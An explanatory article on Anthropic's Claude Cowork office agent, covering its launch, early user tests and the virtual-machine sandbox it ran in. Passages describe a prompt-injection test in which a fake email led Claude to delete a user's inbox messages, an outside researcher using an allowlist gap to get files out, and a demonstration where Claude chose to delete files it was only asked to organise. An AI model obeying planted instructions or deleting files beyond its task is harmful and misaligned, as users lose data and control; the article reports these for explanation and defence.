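# Claude Cowork: Anthropic's January 2026 desktop agent for office files, and what followed its launch

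## Before Cowork: a programming tool used for other work

Claude Cowork is an AI agent for office work from the American company Anthropic. The user gives it a folder on their computer and a task, such as turning receipts into an expense spreadsheet, and Cowork reads, edits and creates files in that folder until it judges the task done. It runs on Claude, the AI model behind Anthropic's chatbot of the same name. Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview, its term for an early version with known gaps, released so that the company can learn from its use. Shares in software companies fell over the following weeks, and press coverage often linked the fall to Cowork.

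Anthropic built Cowork on Claude Code, an agent for programmers that had been out for almost a year. By then people were already using Claude Code for work unrelated to programming.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. It can explain how to sort 2,000 holiday photos by year, but the user still has to sort them. An agent can also use tools to open a file, run a command or search the web. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview*, a guide for developers building agents, defines an agent as an application that plans its own steps and calls tools to complete a task. A chatbot and an agent can use the same model but differ in the program around it, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the harness. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it on the computer and returns the result to the model as text, so the model never accesses the disk directly.

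In the photo example, the user asks for the photos to be sorted into folders by year. The model plans to find the date of each photo, make a folder for each year, and move the photos into the folders. It then writes a command that lists the files with their dates. The harness runs the command and returns 2,000 names, of which, say, 40 have no date. The plan didn't allow for undated photos, so the model changes it to look for a year in their file names. It then makes the folders with the `mkdir` command and moves the photos with `mv`. Finally, it lists the contents of the new folders to count the photos. If there are only 1,998, the model goes through the loop again to deal with the missing two.

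Claude Code follows the same pattern when a programmer asks it to fix a failing test. In Anthropic's example, Claude runs the tests, reads the error message, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. A long job may take dozens of these steps, and the user can interrupt at any point to correct it.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the loop as stopping when Claude judges that it has finished or needs more information. The model that did the work therefore also decides whether the work is complete. This matters less in programming, because a test either passes or fails. A report drafted from someone's notes has no such test, so the user has to read it to check it.

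Memory is another weak point. The model works from the text in its context window, which holds the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of its commands. When the window fills up on a long job, Claude Code replaces the older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost, and advises users to put lasting rules, such as not touching a tax folder, in a separate file that Claude loads at the start of every session.

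### Claude Code and its unexpected uses

Anthropic announced Claude Code on 24 February 2025, in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), as a limited research preview for developers. It could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send finished work to GitHub, a website where many programmers store their code. It ran in a terminal, a window where the user types commands and the computer responds in text. Anthropic said it wanted to learn how developers used Claude for coding.

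Claude Code, a coding tool, turned out to be good for much other work because it can use the terminal. Typed commands can do almost everything a computer does, including renaming files, converting a video, fetching a web page and sending an email. Where no ready-made command exists, the agent can write a short program and run it. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, the British programmer Willison (2026) wrote that he had for some time been calling Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He said it could help with any task that code or terminal commands can achieve, which covers almost anything "provided you know what you're doing with it".

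Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in a post that people had used it to research holidays, build slide decks, clean up their email, cancel subscriptions, recover wedding photos from a hard drive, monitor plant growth and control an oven (reproduced in VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, also described uses involving theatre tickets, tax returns and tomato plants, and wrote that some of these users had no programming background.

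The newsletter post *Claude Coworks*, by thezvi, gives more detailed cases. Nikhil Krishnan, who describes himself as non-technical, spent about an hour setting up a daily email that lists the three messages he most needs to answer, ranked by a scoring system he worked out with Claude. The policy writer Dean Ball used coding agents to create, send and track his invoices, and to gather and analyse every proposed state law on AI.

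These are anecdotes, some of them from Cherny, who runs the product and gave no figures for how common such uses were. They also come largely from people at ease with computers. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), makes a narrower claim than the press coverage did. It says the company had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, and that developers then began using it for "almost everything else". This is decent evidence that the tool could do the work, but much weaker evidence that an accountant or a school secretary would want it to.

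Most people who might have used Claude Code for work other than programming had never tried it. Nolan's *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (2026) gives two reasons, the name and an interface made for coding, and Willison had the same two complaints. Similarly, thezvi writes that "the name and command line scare people". He thinks the obstacle is almost entirely perception, since a terminal and a chat window both take in and return text, and both can accept attachments and run code.

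He is right about the typing, but there is also a practical difference. A tool that can run any command can run a harmful one, and Claude Code's main protection is the approval prompt, which asks the user's permission before the agent takes certain kinds of action. In the Manual setting, Claude asks before it edits a file or runs a command. A programmer can see at a glance that the command `rm -r receipts` deletes a folder called "receipts" and everything in it, but someone who has never used a terminal can only guess, or say yes to everything. Even experts tire of being asked. Willison admits that he habitually runs Claude Code with the prompts switched off, using an option Anthropic named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

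### Connectors, skills and the browser

During 2025 Anthropic also gave Claude several ways to reach beyond the files on one computer. Cowork later took them over.

A connector links Claude to another service, such as email or a shared drive, so that Claude can read from it or act in it. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* gives the examples of searching a user's Google Drive files and sending a message in Slack, a workplace chat service. Claude gets the permissions of the person who connected the service, so it can't open a file that the person can't open. Connectors are useful mainly because they give Claude context. Without one, Claude responds to a request for notes on a product's latest features with a generic template. If it is connected to the team's task tracker, it can write the notes from the tasks the team finished, as Anthropic's *Discover tools that work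 with Claude* describes.

A skill is a set of instructions and files that teaches Claude how to do a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and its announcement, *Introducing Claude Skills*, compares them to the materials a company gives a new employee. A firm might write one that explains how its expense reports should look, with a blank report attached. Claude loads the skill only when a task calls for it.

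Claude in Chrome is an extension for Google's web browser that lets Claude see the page the user is looking at, click buttons and fill in forms. It can, for instance, book a meeting on a website that has no connector. Anthropic began a pilot with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. The *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* record that Anthropic opened a test version to all paying customers on 18 December, less than four weeks before Cowork appeared.

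### Virtual machines and prompt injection

Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer running inside a real one, from the first day. Mac owners who need a Windows program sometimes use a VM to run Windows on their Mac. If the program damages the simulated computer, the Mac is unaffected, except for any folder the owner has shared with the VM. Programmers use the word sandbox for any enclosure, such as a VM, that limits what a program can reach.

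A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but it does not stop prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and an AI that reads the text follows them against its user's wishes. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test with a fake email stating that messages needed to be deleted for security reasons. Claude read the email while going through the user's inbox and deleted the user's messages without asking.

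*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, traces the weakness to how language models work. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form. Programmers can prevent it by marking whatever a visitor types as data, so the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent mark. A model receives the user's request and the attacker's email as one stream of text and predicts what should come next. The agency concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

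In 2025 Anthropic tested the browser pilot on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack, with Claude in a mode that let it act largely without asking. With no special defences, 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. New defences reduced that to 11.2 per cent, which is still a lot for software with access to someone's email. In August 2026 Anthropic reported in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that no attack in its initial Cowork evaluation, first developed for the pilot, had succeeded against three newer models, even without the extra filters it normally adds. But attackers keep inventing new methods, which a set of attacks from 2025 cannot measure, and Cowork was launched on a model older than those three, Claude Opus 4.5.

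### Plans, prices and the per-seat subscription

In January 2026 Anthropic offered a free version of Claude and four paid plans. Individuals could subscribe to Pro for $20 a month, or to Max, which cost $100 or $200 a month depending on how much they wanted to use it. Organisations could subscribe to Team or Enterprise. A later version of Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* product page lists Team at $20 a month per seat, for groups of 2 to 150 people; Enterprise adds controls for administrators and reports on how staff use the product.

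Much of the software industry charges per seat, meaning that the customer pays a recurring fee for each person who uses the program. At $20 a month per seat, a company with 100 users pays $2,000 a month, and the seller's income grows as its customers hire.

It also shrinks when they need fewer users, and by 2025 some investors and software executives already worried that AI would cause this. If an agent let 60 people do what 100 did before, the customer in the example could drop 40 seats, and the seller would lose $800 a month even though the customer stayed. Some also feared that customers would have an agent write a simple replacement program and cancel the subscription. Claude Code made that easier to imagine, since people with little or no training were already building small tools with it.

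The way connectors work gives some reason to doubt the first fear. Claude normally uses the permissions of the person it works for, so an employee who reaches a service only through Claude still needs an account there, and the seller can still charge for it. The exception is custom connectors, which a company can set up with a single shared login. A whole department might then use the service through one paid seat, if the seller's terms allow it.

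## The launch on 12 January 2026 and what Cowork could do

Anthropic announced Cowork on Monday 12 January 2026, US time, and released it that day to subscribers with a Mac on Max, its most expensive plan for individuals. People on other plans could join a waiting list. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Cowork is a more accessible version of Claude Code* (2026), last updated at 8.05 pm New York time on 12 January, describes the preview as available "starting today". Much of the coverage is dated 13 January. It was already the 13th in London when SiliconANGLE's article was updated, and Fortune ran its story the next morning.

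Anthropic opened Cowork to Pro subscribers on 16 January, which lowered the minimum price of access from $100 a month to $20, and to Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January. The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude Cowork AI agent to all Pro subscribers* reports that Anthropic warned Pro subscribers they might reach their usage limits sooner than in chat, because Cowork uses more tokens, the fragments of text in which AI companies measure use. A job that takes 40 steps uses far more tokens than one answer in a chat.

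### A session from the user's side

Cowork was a third tab in the Claude desktop app, next to Chat and Code. It opened with suggested tasks such as "Crunch data", "Organize files" and "Prep for the day", according to Anthropic's tutorial *Cowork, a research preview*. The user chose a folder and typed a request. Anthropic advised asking for a finished product, such as a slide deck with three main themes, because a request for help understanding some research gives Claude a less definite goal.

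Claude might then ask a few questions and propose a plan. Once it started, a sidebar showed the steps done and still to do, the files and connectors in use, and the files it had made. The app mostly hid the commands Claude ran. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, the policy writer Dean Ball noted that it displayed only "using bash" (bash is a program that runs typed commands) and that clicking on this showed the detail.

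The user could watch, correct Claude partway through, or leave and come back to finished files in the folder. They could also queue further requests while the first was still running, which Anthropic compared to "leaving messages for a coworker". For bigger jobs, Claude could start sub-agents, helpers that each begin with an empty context window and work at the same time. For example, it could compare four suppliers by giving each one to a separate sub-agent and then combining what they found.

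Anthropic's announcement gave three examples of tasks: sorting and renaming the files in a downloads folder, making a spreadsheet of expenses from screenshots, and drafting a report from scattered notes. The results get harder to check in that order, since a user can see at a glance whether files are sorted but has to compare a report with the notes. The tutorial's examples were more ambitious. In one, Claude searches the user's email and calendar for the details of a week in Lisbon, looks up the weather and restaurants on the web, and writes an itinerary. In another, it reads every contract in a folder and lists the renewal dates and obligations.

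### Willison's unpublished drafts

On launch day, Willison tried Cowork on his folder of unfinished blog posts. He asked it to look at the drafts he had started in the past three months, search his website to check that he hadn't already published them, and suggest the ones closest to being ready.

Cowork first ran a command that listed the text files changed in the past 90 days and found 46. This wasn't quite what he had asked for, because the list would also include any old draft he had recently edited. It then ran 44 web searches, all restricted to his site, and produced a ranked list of three drafts. The first was a long piece called "Frequently Argued Questions about LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude), which Cowork described as needing only a final review. The second was a short piece about viewing the logs of coding sessions. Cowork noted that he had published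 something related on 25 December but treated the draft as a separate piece. The third was an upgrade guide for people who write plugins for Datasette, his data-publishing software.

The third suggestion was wrong. Willison had already published the guide in Datasette's documentation and had never meant it for his blog. Cowork could not have found this out by searching his blog, the only place he had told it to look. He still said the answer was good and had found exactly what he needed, and he could dismiss the bad suggestion at once because he had written the guide.

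He then asked for a page of "exciting animated encouragements" to get him to publish. Cowork made one with pulsing rockets, falling confetti and a progress bar that showed the top draft as 95 per cent ready. The page worked, but he couldn't find a way to close the sidebar, which squeezed the page into a thin column.

### Tests on files and documents

Willison is an expert, so his success is weak evidence of how well Cowork works for the people it was meant for. Stefan Wolpers is closer to them. He trains managers of software projects, is not a developer, and stopped using command lines when he left DOS, the text-based system that PCs ran before Windows. In *Claude Cowork: AI Agents' Email Moment for Non-Coding Agile Practitioners* (2026), published on 14 January, he describes giving Cowork a messy folder of 142 saved prompts for a course he teaches, along with the course's curriculum. Cowork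 asked three questions and proposed to convert all 142 into plain text files, sort them and write an index. Partway through, Anthropic's overloaded servers returned an error, but when he tried again later, Cowork resumed where it had stopped.

He ended up with 128 prompts in 10 folders that followed the curriculum, plus the index. He was delighted, but he doesn't explain what happened to the other 14 prompts, which may have been duplicates. Cowork had left the original folder alone, so he could still check. A user who trusted the result and deleted the originals might have lost those 14 prompts.

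Wolpers also concluded that Cowork works better with files that are already organized, because it relies on folder and file names to identify them. A test on a much messier folder partly supports this. Wondering About AI's *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files*, written in late January or early February, describes a downloads folder neglected for years. Cowork sorted the files by type into 11 folders within a few minutes. It then made subfolders based on names and contents, including one for 226 AI-generated images, and found 2 GB of outdated installers. The job took about 20 minutes of the owner's attention.

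Renaming files was harder. Cowork opened files with names like "bbbb.docx" and "Untitled (12).png" and renamed 17 documents and 50 images. The owner guessed that about 70 per cent of its suggestions were accurate. If that holds for all 67 files, about 20 now have misleading names, which can be worse than meaningless ones because people may rely on them.

Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a technology podcast, gave Cowork 320 transcripts and asked for the 10 most important themes and the 10 most counterintuitive truths. Cowork took 15 minutes, and both he and thezvi thought the result was good. Neither describes checking it against the transcripts, which few people would do, and a reader couldn't tell from the answer alone whether Cowork had missed an important theme.

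Claire Vo, the founder of ChatPRD, an AI tool for product managers, had Cowork write a brief on her company's competitors. coworkhow's *Claude Cowork Review*, an unofficial retelling of the posts in which she described her tests, reports that the research and the document took about five minutes and that she found both "fine". Next to the document she also found a file called `create-brief.js`, the program Cowork had written to produce it. When she had Cowork turn a document into slides, web pages appeared in her file list, and she thought it had misunderstood her. The pages were an intermediate step, and she got her slides. She could work that out because she knows software, but someone without that background, such as a school secretary, might reasonably have stopped the job.

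### Tests that reached into other services

Cowork was less reliable with work outside the folder. Vo's first task was "Prep for the day", one of Anthropic's own suggestions, which needs the user's calendar. According to coworkhow, she connected her Google Calendar, but Cowork couldn't use the connection even after she restarted the app. Cowork then tried to open the calendar in her browser, but she wasn't comfortable with that and gave up.

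Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, did let Cowork use his browser, and got much further. Every's *Vibe Check* describes the tests he and his colleague Kieran Klaassen ran on a launch-day livestream, which Anthropic staff joined for part of the time. Shipper asked Cowork to compare how he had spent the past month with his goals. It scrolled through his calendar for about an hour and sorted his meetings into categories, accurately in his view. It found many one-to-one meetings and many podcasts. According to Every, Claude would have stopped after a few turns in ordinary chat.

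He also wanted to know how many people had clicked a certain button on Every's website, something he would normally have asked an engineer. He was already logged in to the company's analytics service, so Cowork opened it in the browser, found the right page and reported 4,000 clicks. When he asked for a reply to an email about a dinner speech, the Gmail connector failed, so Cowork used the browser instead. The draft sounded like him and needed few changes.

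Cowork failed when Shipper asked it to copy-edit a Google Doc. He gave it the house style rules as a skill and asked it to enter its corrections as suggestions. It switched the document to the right mode but had trouble selecting the text to change, and his coaching didn't help much. Klaassen got better results with skills. He asked for a chair in the Swiss design style, and Cowork combined two skills he had written, one on design and one on 3D printing, to produce a file he could print.

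Cowork completed several of these tasks by falling back on the browser, but that is a slow way to read a calendar, and it gives the agent access to whatever the user is logged in to. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had made connections to other services more reliable within the first week, but they were evidently still a problem later in the month. Brian Madden, a technology executive at the software company Citrix who had tested Cowork for several weeks, complained of broken connectors and destroyed files in *Claude Cowork Is a Productivity Test Enterprises May Fail* (Barry, 2026), published on 29 January. He also said that Cowork sometimes abandoned a task at random or skipped steps. Chad Lohrli, whose company Cadre AI runs its operations on Claude, told Barry that Cowork produced spreadsheets with working formulas and reports that needed little cleaning up. Neither man said how often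 Cowork succeeded or failed, so both accounts can be true.

### What was missing

The tutorial and the early users listed several gaps:

- Cowork ran only in the Mac app, with no version for Windows, phones or the web. Anthropic said at launch that it planned a Windows version, which came out on 10 February.
- Sessions stayed on the computer where they began. Anthropic planned to add syncing between devices.
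- Claude's memory of earlier conversations did not work in Cowork. That is probably why Cowork asked Shipper about his priorities, which he thought Claude already knew.
- Users could not share a session, or use projects, the feature that keeps related chats and documents together.
- A conversation could not move between Chat and Cowork once it had started.
- The app had to stay open until the task was done, so a user who handed over an hour's work could walk away from the laptop but couldn't shut it.

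Felix Rieseberg, an Anthropic engineer who worked on Cowork, told Every that its separate tab was a "construction site", where his team could ship changes almost daily without disrupting Chat. He did not expect the tab to stay separate permanently. By the end of the first week, users could rename sessions and preview files more easily, and the app asked for confirmation before deleting files.

### Early judgements

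Willison considered Cowork a smart product, more or less Claude Code with a friendlier interface and a ready-made sandbox. Vo doubted that it had an audience yet. She argued that it showed too much of its workings for a beginner and was too limited for anyone who could use a terminal. She also found that it asked permission too often, especially to open files, though she got better results from it than from ordinary chat. A user quoted by thezvi offered one counterexample to her point about beginners. His mother had struggled with earlier ways of letting Claude work on her computer but took to Cowork with enthusiasm. There was little other evidence about beginners, because few of them were paying for Max.

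Some start-up founders saw Cowork as a threat. Its abilities overlapped with those of dozens of start-ups that had raised money to organise files, generate documents or extract data, Nolan reported on 13 January. These companies often build on models from Anthropic or its rivals, so their supplier had become a competitor. One of them, Eigent, said the release had killed its product, according to thezvi. Others replied that a company could still compete if it had deep knowledge of one field or a product better designed for one kind of work. The January tests suggest that this depends on the job. A market research specialist may be able to produce a better brief than one its reader calls "fine", but a start-up would probably struggle to charge for sorting a downloads folder when Claude does it as part of a $20 subscription.

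Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* raised the problem of "workslop", AI output so full of mistakes that correcting it takes more time than the AI saved. Anthropic replied that it had built Cowork with this worry in mind. It said that Cowork had the same architecture as Claude Code, and that software engineers would not rely on Claude Code for real products if its output needed constant correction. Anthropic added that Cowork keeps users involved so they can steer it.

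The comparison with engineers is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can run tests on a competitor brief or a set of podcast themes. Steering is also hard to reconcile with the invitation to step away and come back to finished work. Nik Kale, an engineer at the network equipment maker Cisco, called autonomy that needs constant supervision "delegation with anxiety" and told Barry that in many workplaces the time saved on doing a task goes into checking the result.

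## How Cowork ran on the user's Mac at launch

Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine (VM) with its own operating system and disk, rather than directly on the user's Mac. This is partly why Anthropic could invite people to walk away from a running task. The main thing the VM shared with the Mac was the connected folder, which the user had allowed Cowork to read and change.

Anthropic published little about this design at launch, so most of the early details came from people who inspected the app. Willison noticed on launch day that Cowork's first command gave the location of his drafts as `/sessions/zealous-bold-ramanujan/mnt/blog-drafts`, which looked to him like a folder inside a sandbox. He had Claude Code search the app's files, then asked Cowork to describe the computer it was running on. He posted both results on GitHub, as simonw, in *Linux Container Environment Report* (2026).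 A user named btucker posted a similar analysis in the Hacker News thread on Anthropic's announcement. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic confirmed in the same thread that Cowork used a full VM with only the user's chosen folders visible inside it.

*How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, is Anthropic's own detailed account. It matches the outsiders' reports on the main design. Those reports need some care on smaller points, because Claude wrote much of the text in the early ones. For example, the diagram in simonw's report shows a sandboxing program called Bubblewrap wrapped around the VM. A commenter asked whether it should be inside instead. He was right, since Bubblewrap is a Linux program and the report's own list of running processes shows it inside the VM.

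### A Linux computer inside the Mac

The VM used Apple's Virtualization framework, the part of macOS that lets apps run VMs. The Claude app downloaded a ready-made disk image containing Ubuntu, a common version of the Linux operating system. According to simonw's report, the VM had four processor cores and 3.8 GB of memory, and it needed a Mac with one of Apple's own chips and macOS 13 or later.

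*A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization*, another outsider's analysis, includes logs from the start of a session. The app started the VM, which was ready eight seconds later, and then installed Claude Code in it. When the user began a task, Claude Code started under a new Linux account with a random name, in this case "vigilant-youthful-carson".

The app also mounted the connected folder, making it appear inside the VM while the files stayed on the Mac's disk. Anthropic's account lists one other mounted folder, `.claude`, which holds Claude's settings. Willison and btucker also found folders for skills and for the user's uploads. According to btucker's list, Claude could read the skills but not change them.

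Felix Rieseberg later gave three reasons for using a VM. Claude can solve many problems by writing a small program, and it needs a computer where it can install whatever that program requires. A VM also offers firmer guarantees than the other sandboxes his team had considered. And with a VM, Claude asks fewer questions of people who can't judge the answers. He told the podcast Latent Space, in *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, that he didn't want to have to ask a lawyer for permission to install Homebrew, a tool programmers use to install other software.

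The design had drawbacks. The VM's disk took up 10 GB, and one person who replied to Rieseberg found it a week after clicking the Cowork tab by accident. Cowork also couldn't work if the VM failed to start. On launch day, a user in the Hacker News thread reported that the app froze at "Starting Claude's workspace" every time he opened it, until he deleted the VM's files. Because of such failures, Anthropic later moved the agent out of the VM but kept running its commands inside. Companies complained that the security software on their employees' computers couldn't monitor what was happening in the VM.

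### One request, from sentence to renamed file

Suppose a user connects a folder called Receipts, which holds 30 PDFs with names like `scan_014.pdf`, and types "Rename these by date and shop".

1. The app passes the sentence to Claude Code in the VM. Claude Code sends it, with a list of the available tools, to the Claude model on Anthropic's servers.
2. The model replies with a command that lists the files in the folder. Claude Code runs the command and sends the 30 names back to the model.
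3. The names contain no dates, so the model writes a short program that extracts the text of each receipt. Claude Code runs it, and it finds no text in four of the files, which are photographs.
4. The model changes the program to use Tesseract, a tool that recognises text in images. *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization* found it already installed in the VM.
5. The model now has the dates and the shops, and sends commands such as `mv scan_014.pdf 2025-11-03-hardware.pdf`.
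6. The VM passes each change to macOS, which renames the real file on the Mac's disk. The new name appears in the user's folder straight away.
7. The model lists the folder again to check the result, then writes a short report, which the app displays. It might say that 29 files have new names and that one receipt had no date.

Toback (2026) describes a real test that went much the same way in *What Claude Cowork Actually Does*, published on a Duke University site. He gave Cowork a PDF receipt from a purchasing card and asked for the data and a cover sheet. Cowork wrote a Python program, ran it, hit an error, corrected the program and delivered the finished files. Toback pointed out that Claude's ordinary chat could have written nearly the same program, but Cowork also ran it, so he didn't have to open a terminal or install anything.

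Cowork hung when Toback lost his internet connection for a couple of minutes during a task. Restarting the app and the computer didn't help, and he eventually had to clear the app's stored data. He thinks the VM kept running on his Mac while the part of the system on Anthropic's servers lost track of the task.

The model's location also matters for privacy, because when Claude reads a receipt, the text goes to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's tutorial described Cowork as running "locally on your desktop", which was true of the commands and files but not the model. Some people in the Hacker News thread were alarmed that users would send their bank statements to Anthropic, while others said they already kept theirs in someone else's cloud.

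### Four separate limits

Four limits applied to a request like this one: which folders Cowork could see, which internet addresses its code could contact, which connectors it could use, and which actions needed the user's approval.

The folder limit kept Claude's commands away from the rest of the Mac. A command running in the VM couldn't open the user's photo library, because the library wasn't in the VM. Passwords and other login details also stayed outside it, in the Mac's keychain. A symbolic link, which is a small file that points to another location, might sit inside Receipts but lead to a tax folder elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic notes that the app therefore has to work out where a link leads before deciding whether to allow access.

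Outsiders disagreed about what privileges Claude had inside the VM. Pluto Security, which examined a later version, found that the VM's background service ran with full administrator rights, and concluded that every program it started had them too. Anthropic's account and Willison's report both describe Claude Code as running under an ordinary account. That seems right, since a service with full rights can start a program with fewer, and Pluto Security also found a separate account for each session. Pluto Security agreed with Anthropic that the Mac's protection came from the VM's isolation.

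The limit on internet addresses applied to the code that Claude ran. On launch day a user asked Cowork to fetch several websites that he managed, and every attempt failed. Marshallofsound, who was answering questions for the Cowork team in the thread, explained that Cowork used the same list of permitted addresses as the user's account on Claude's website, and that users could add to it. *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization* later counted 22 entries on the list. Most were sites where programmers download software, and the rest included Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to reach the model. Btucker found that the VM had no network connection of its own, so all its traffic had to go through the Claude app on the Mac.

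In the version that Pluto Security tested, web searches went through Anthropic's servers rather than directly from the VM to a search engine. This may be why Cowork could run 44 searches for Willison while other users couldn't fetch their own websites. The list also didn't restrict what Claude sent to a permitted address, and an outside researcher later used this gap to get files out.

Connectors let Claude work beyond both of these limits. If a user switched on an email connector, Claude could read messages that had never been in the connected folder, and any changes it made happened in the email account, where the VM had no control. Claude in Chrome went furthest beyond these limits because it worked outside the VM, in the user's own logged-in browser. A user who connected only the Receipts folder but also switched on the browser extension gave Cowork access to the sites they were logged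 in to as well.

Anthropic was less clear about when Cowork had to show an approval prompt. Its tutorial stated that Claude "asks permission before writing". In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised that Claude would ask before "any significant actions", but didn't define them, so a user couldn't tell whether Claude would ask 30 times, once or not at all when renaming 30 receipts. Anthropic also warned in the announcement that Claude could delete local files "if it's instructed to". A reader on Hacker News asked what this meant, because in Anthropic's demonstration the user had asked only for help organising a desktop, and Claude had decided to delete files.

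Claire Vo thought Cowork asked for approval too often, while Willison's account of his session mentions no approval prompts. According to btucker's analysis, when Claude Code needed permission, it sent a request out of the VM to the app, which showed it to the user. At launch, Anthropic had not yet added the confirmation before deletions.

### Why files in the connected folder were still at risk

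The app mounted the Receipts folder in the VM instead of copying it, so any changes Claude made affected the original files. Anthropic acknowledges in its account that a compromised Claude could still damage whatever was in the folder. In a later help page, Anthropic told users that isolation protects the computer from the code Claude runs but doesn't change what Claude can do with the access it has.

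When a Mac user deletes a file in the usual way, it goes to the Trash, where the user can recover it. A Linux command such as `rm` skips the Trash. DZone, a site for software developers, therefore advises readers to back up a folder before their first Cowork session. Overwriting a file can do just as much harm and is easier to miss. A user will probably notice if a budget spreadsheet disappears, but may not notice for months that Claude has replaced its formulas with fixed numbers.

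Commenters in the Hacker News thread about the launch suggested several ways to restore earlier versions of files. One asked whether the app copied the folder when mounting it, which would make it easy to go back. Several proposed Git, which programmers use to record each version of their code. Others replied that Git suits text but not photos or office documents, because it may have to store a complete new copy each time one changes. macOS can also take snapshots of a disk, but Cowork didn't use them. One developer said that most of his programmer colleagues didn't even have Time Machine, Apple's backup system, switched on.

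Users could protect their original files by duplicating a folder in Finder and connecting the duplicate. This took a few seconds for 30 receipts but was less practical for a large photo library. Users also lost some of the convenience of having Claude work where the files already were.

The sources disagree about what happened to files that Claude left in the VM outside the connected folder. Simon Willison reported that the VM's files reset between tasks, and Pluto Security found that the VM wiped its session disk at every start. But logs in *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization* show that on 28 February the app recovered the home folder of a session that began on 13 January. The logs are better evidence for the first version, since Willison's report was Claude's description of a single session and Pluto Security examined a later release. Either way, the connected folder was the safe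 place for finished work because it was on the Mac's own disk.

### How Cowork differed from Claude Code

Willison had thought Cowork was more or less Claude Code with a ready-made sandbox. After finding the VM, he added that it was more than a sandbox for files. Rieseberg similarly described Cowork as Claude Code in a VM with a few more guardrails.

Cowork was nearly the same program as Claude Code, but the environment it ran in gave it quite different access. Claude Code at first relied on approval prompts, and Anthropic later added an optional sandbox that uses macOS's built-in protections.

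| | Claude Code with approval prompts | Claude Code with its sandbox | Cowork at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | Directly on the Mac | On the Mac, within limits that macOS enforces | In a Linux VM |
| Files it can read | Files across the Mac | Files across the Mac | The connected folder, Claude's settings, skills and uploads |
| Files it can change | Any that the user approves | Those in the project folder | Mainly those in the connected folder |
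| Internet access for commands | When the user approves | Off by default | Permitted addresses only |

Anthropic had good reason not to rely on approval prompts for office workers. Its usage data showed that people approved about 93 per cent of the prompts in Claude Code and paid less attention as the number grew. Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent, but a process outside the sandbox could still let a command run without it, so a tired user or a persuasive hidden instruction might get a harmful command through. Anthropic says that nothing outside the VM could make such an exception in the first version of Cowork.

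Anthropic said Claude ran in the VM with "no awareness it was sandboxed". That may have been true when a session started, but Claude could easily find out. When Willison asked it to report on its surroundings, it identified the VM and listed the restrictions on its own account.

The VM also kept Claude from using some useful tools on the Mac, though this would matter little to someone who had never written a command. A programmer in the Hacker News thread had written his own command for booking tennis courts. Claude Code could run it, but Cowork couldn't, even with the right folder connected, because the command was made for the Mac and Cowork ran Linux. The programmer thought this made Cowork less useful but "a lot safer".

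Cowork and Claude Code also differed in the instructions Anthropic gave the model. Rieseberg told Latent Space that his team instructed Cowork to plan more and ask users more questions about what they wanted, because office tasks tend to be longer and vaguer than programming tasks. The team didn't want Claude to work for four hours and come back with the wrong thing. It also tested Cowork on work from fields such as finance and law, while Claude Code's tests were mostly about programming. Rieseberg wasn't sure this tuning would still matter after another three generations of models.

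## Built in a week and a half, with code written by Claude Code

Anthropic's staff said they built Cowork in about a week and a half and that Claude Code wrote all or nearly all of the code. Both claims are believable, but the week and a half followed long preparation, and writing code is only part of making a product.

### What Anthropic's staff said

The claims that Cowork was built in a week and a half and that its code was written by Claude Code came from two Anthropic employees, Felix Rieseberg and Boris Cherny, on X and in a livestream. Anthropic's launch announcement makes neither claim, and mentions only that Cowork and Claude Code have the same foundations.

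"We sprinted at this for the last week and a half," Rieseberg said on launch day, in a livestream where Dan Shipper and Kieran Klaassen were testing Cowork, according to Business News Orange County's *Anthropic says its buzzy new Claude Cowork tool was mostly built by AI* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article. The subject came up about 36 minutes in, according to the episode page of Shipper's podcast, AI & I. Rieseberg also called the release a "very early Alpha" with a lot of rough edges.

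Rieseberg posted on X that "@claudeai wrote Cowork". Cherny also posted about it, but reports quote him differently. Business Insider's article and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* quote him as saying that Claude Code wrote "pretty much" all of the code. Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026) quotes him as saying "all", and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Claude Code Coded Claude Cowork*, a newsletter post from the day after the launch, quotes his post as "All of it". If these quotations are right, Cherny used both wordings, perhaps in replies to different people, and the press didn't exaggerate his claim.

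His later statements also varied. On 24 January, Fortune (2026) reported him saying that the team had "largely" used Claude Code. Around May, he told Platformer, in *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, that Claude Code had written 100 per cent of its own code for over six months, and that the same was true of Cowork.

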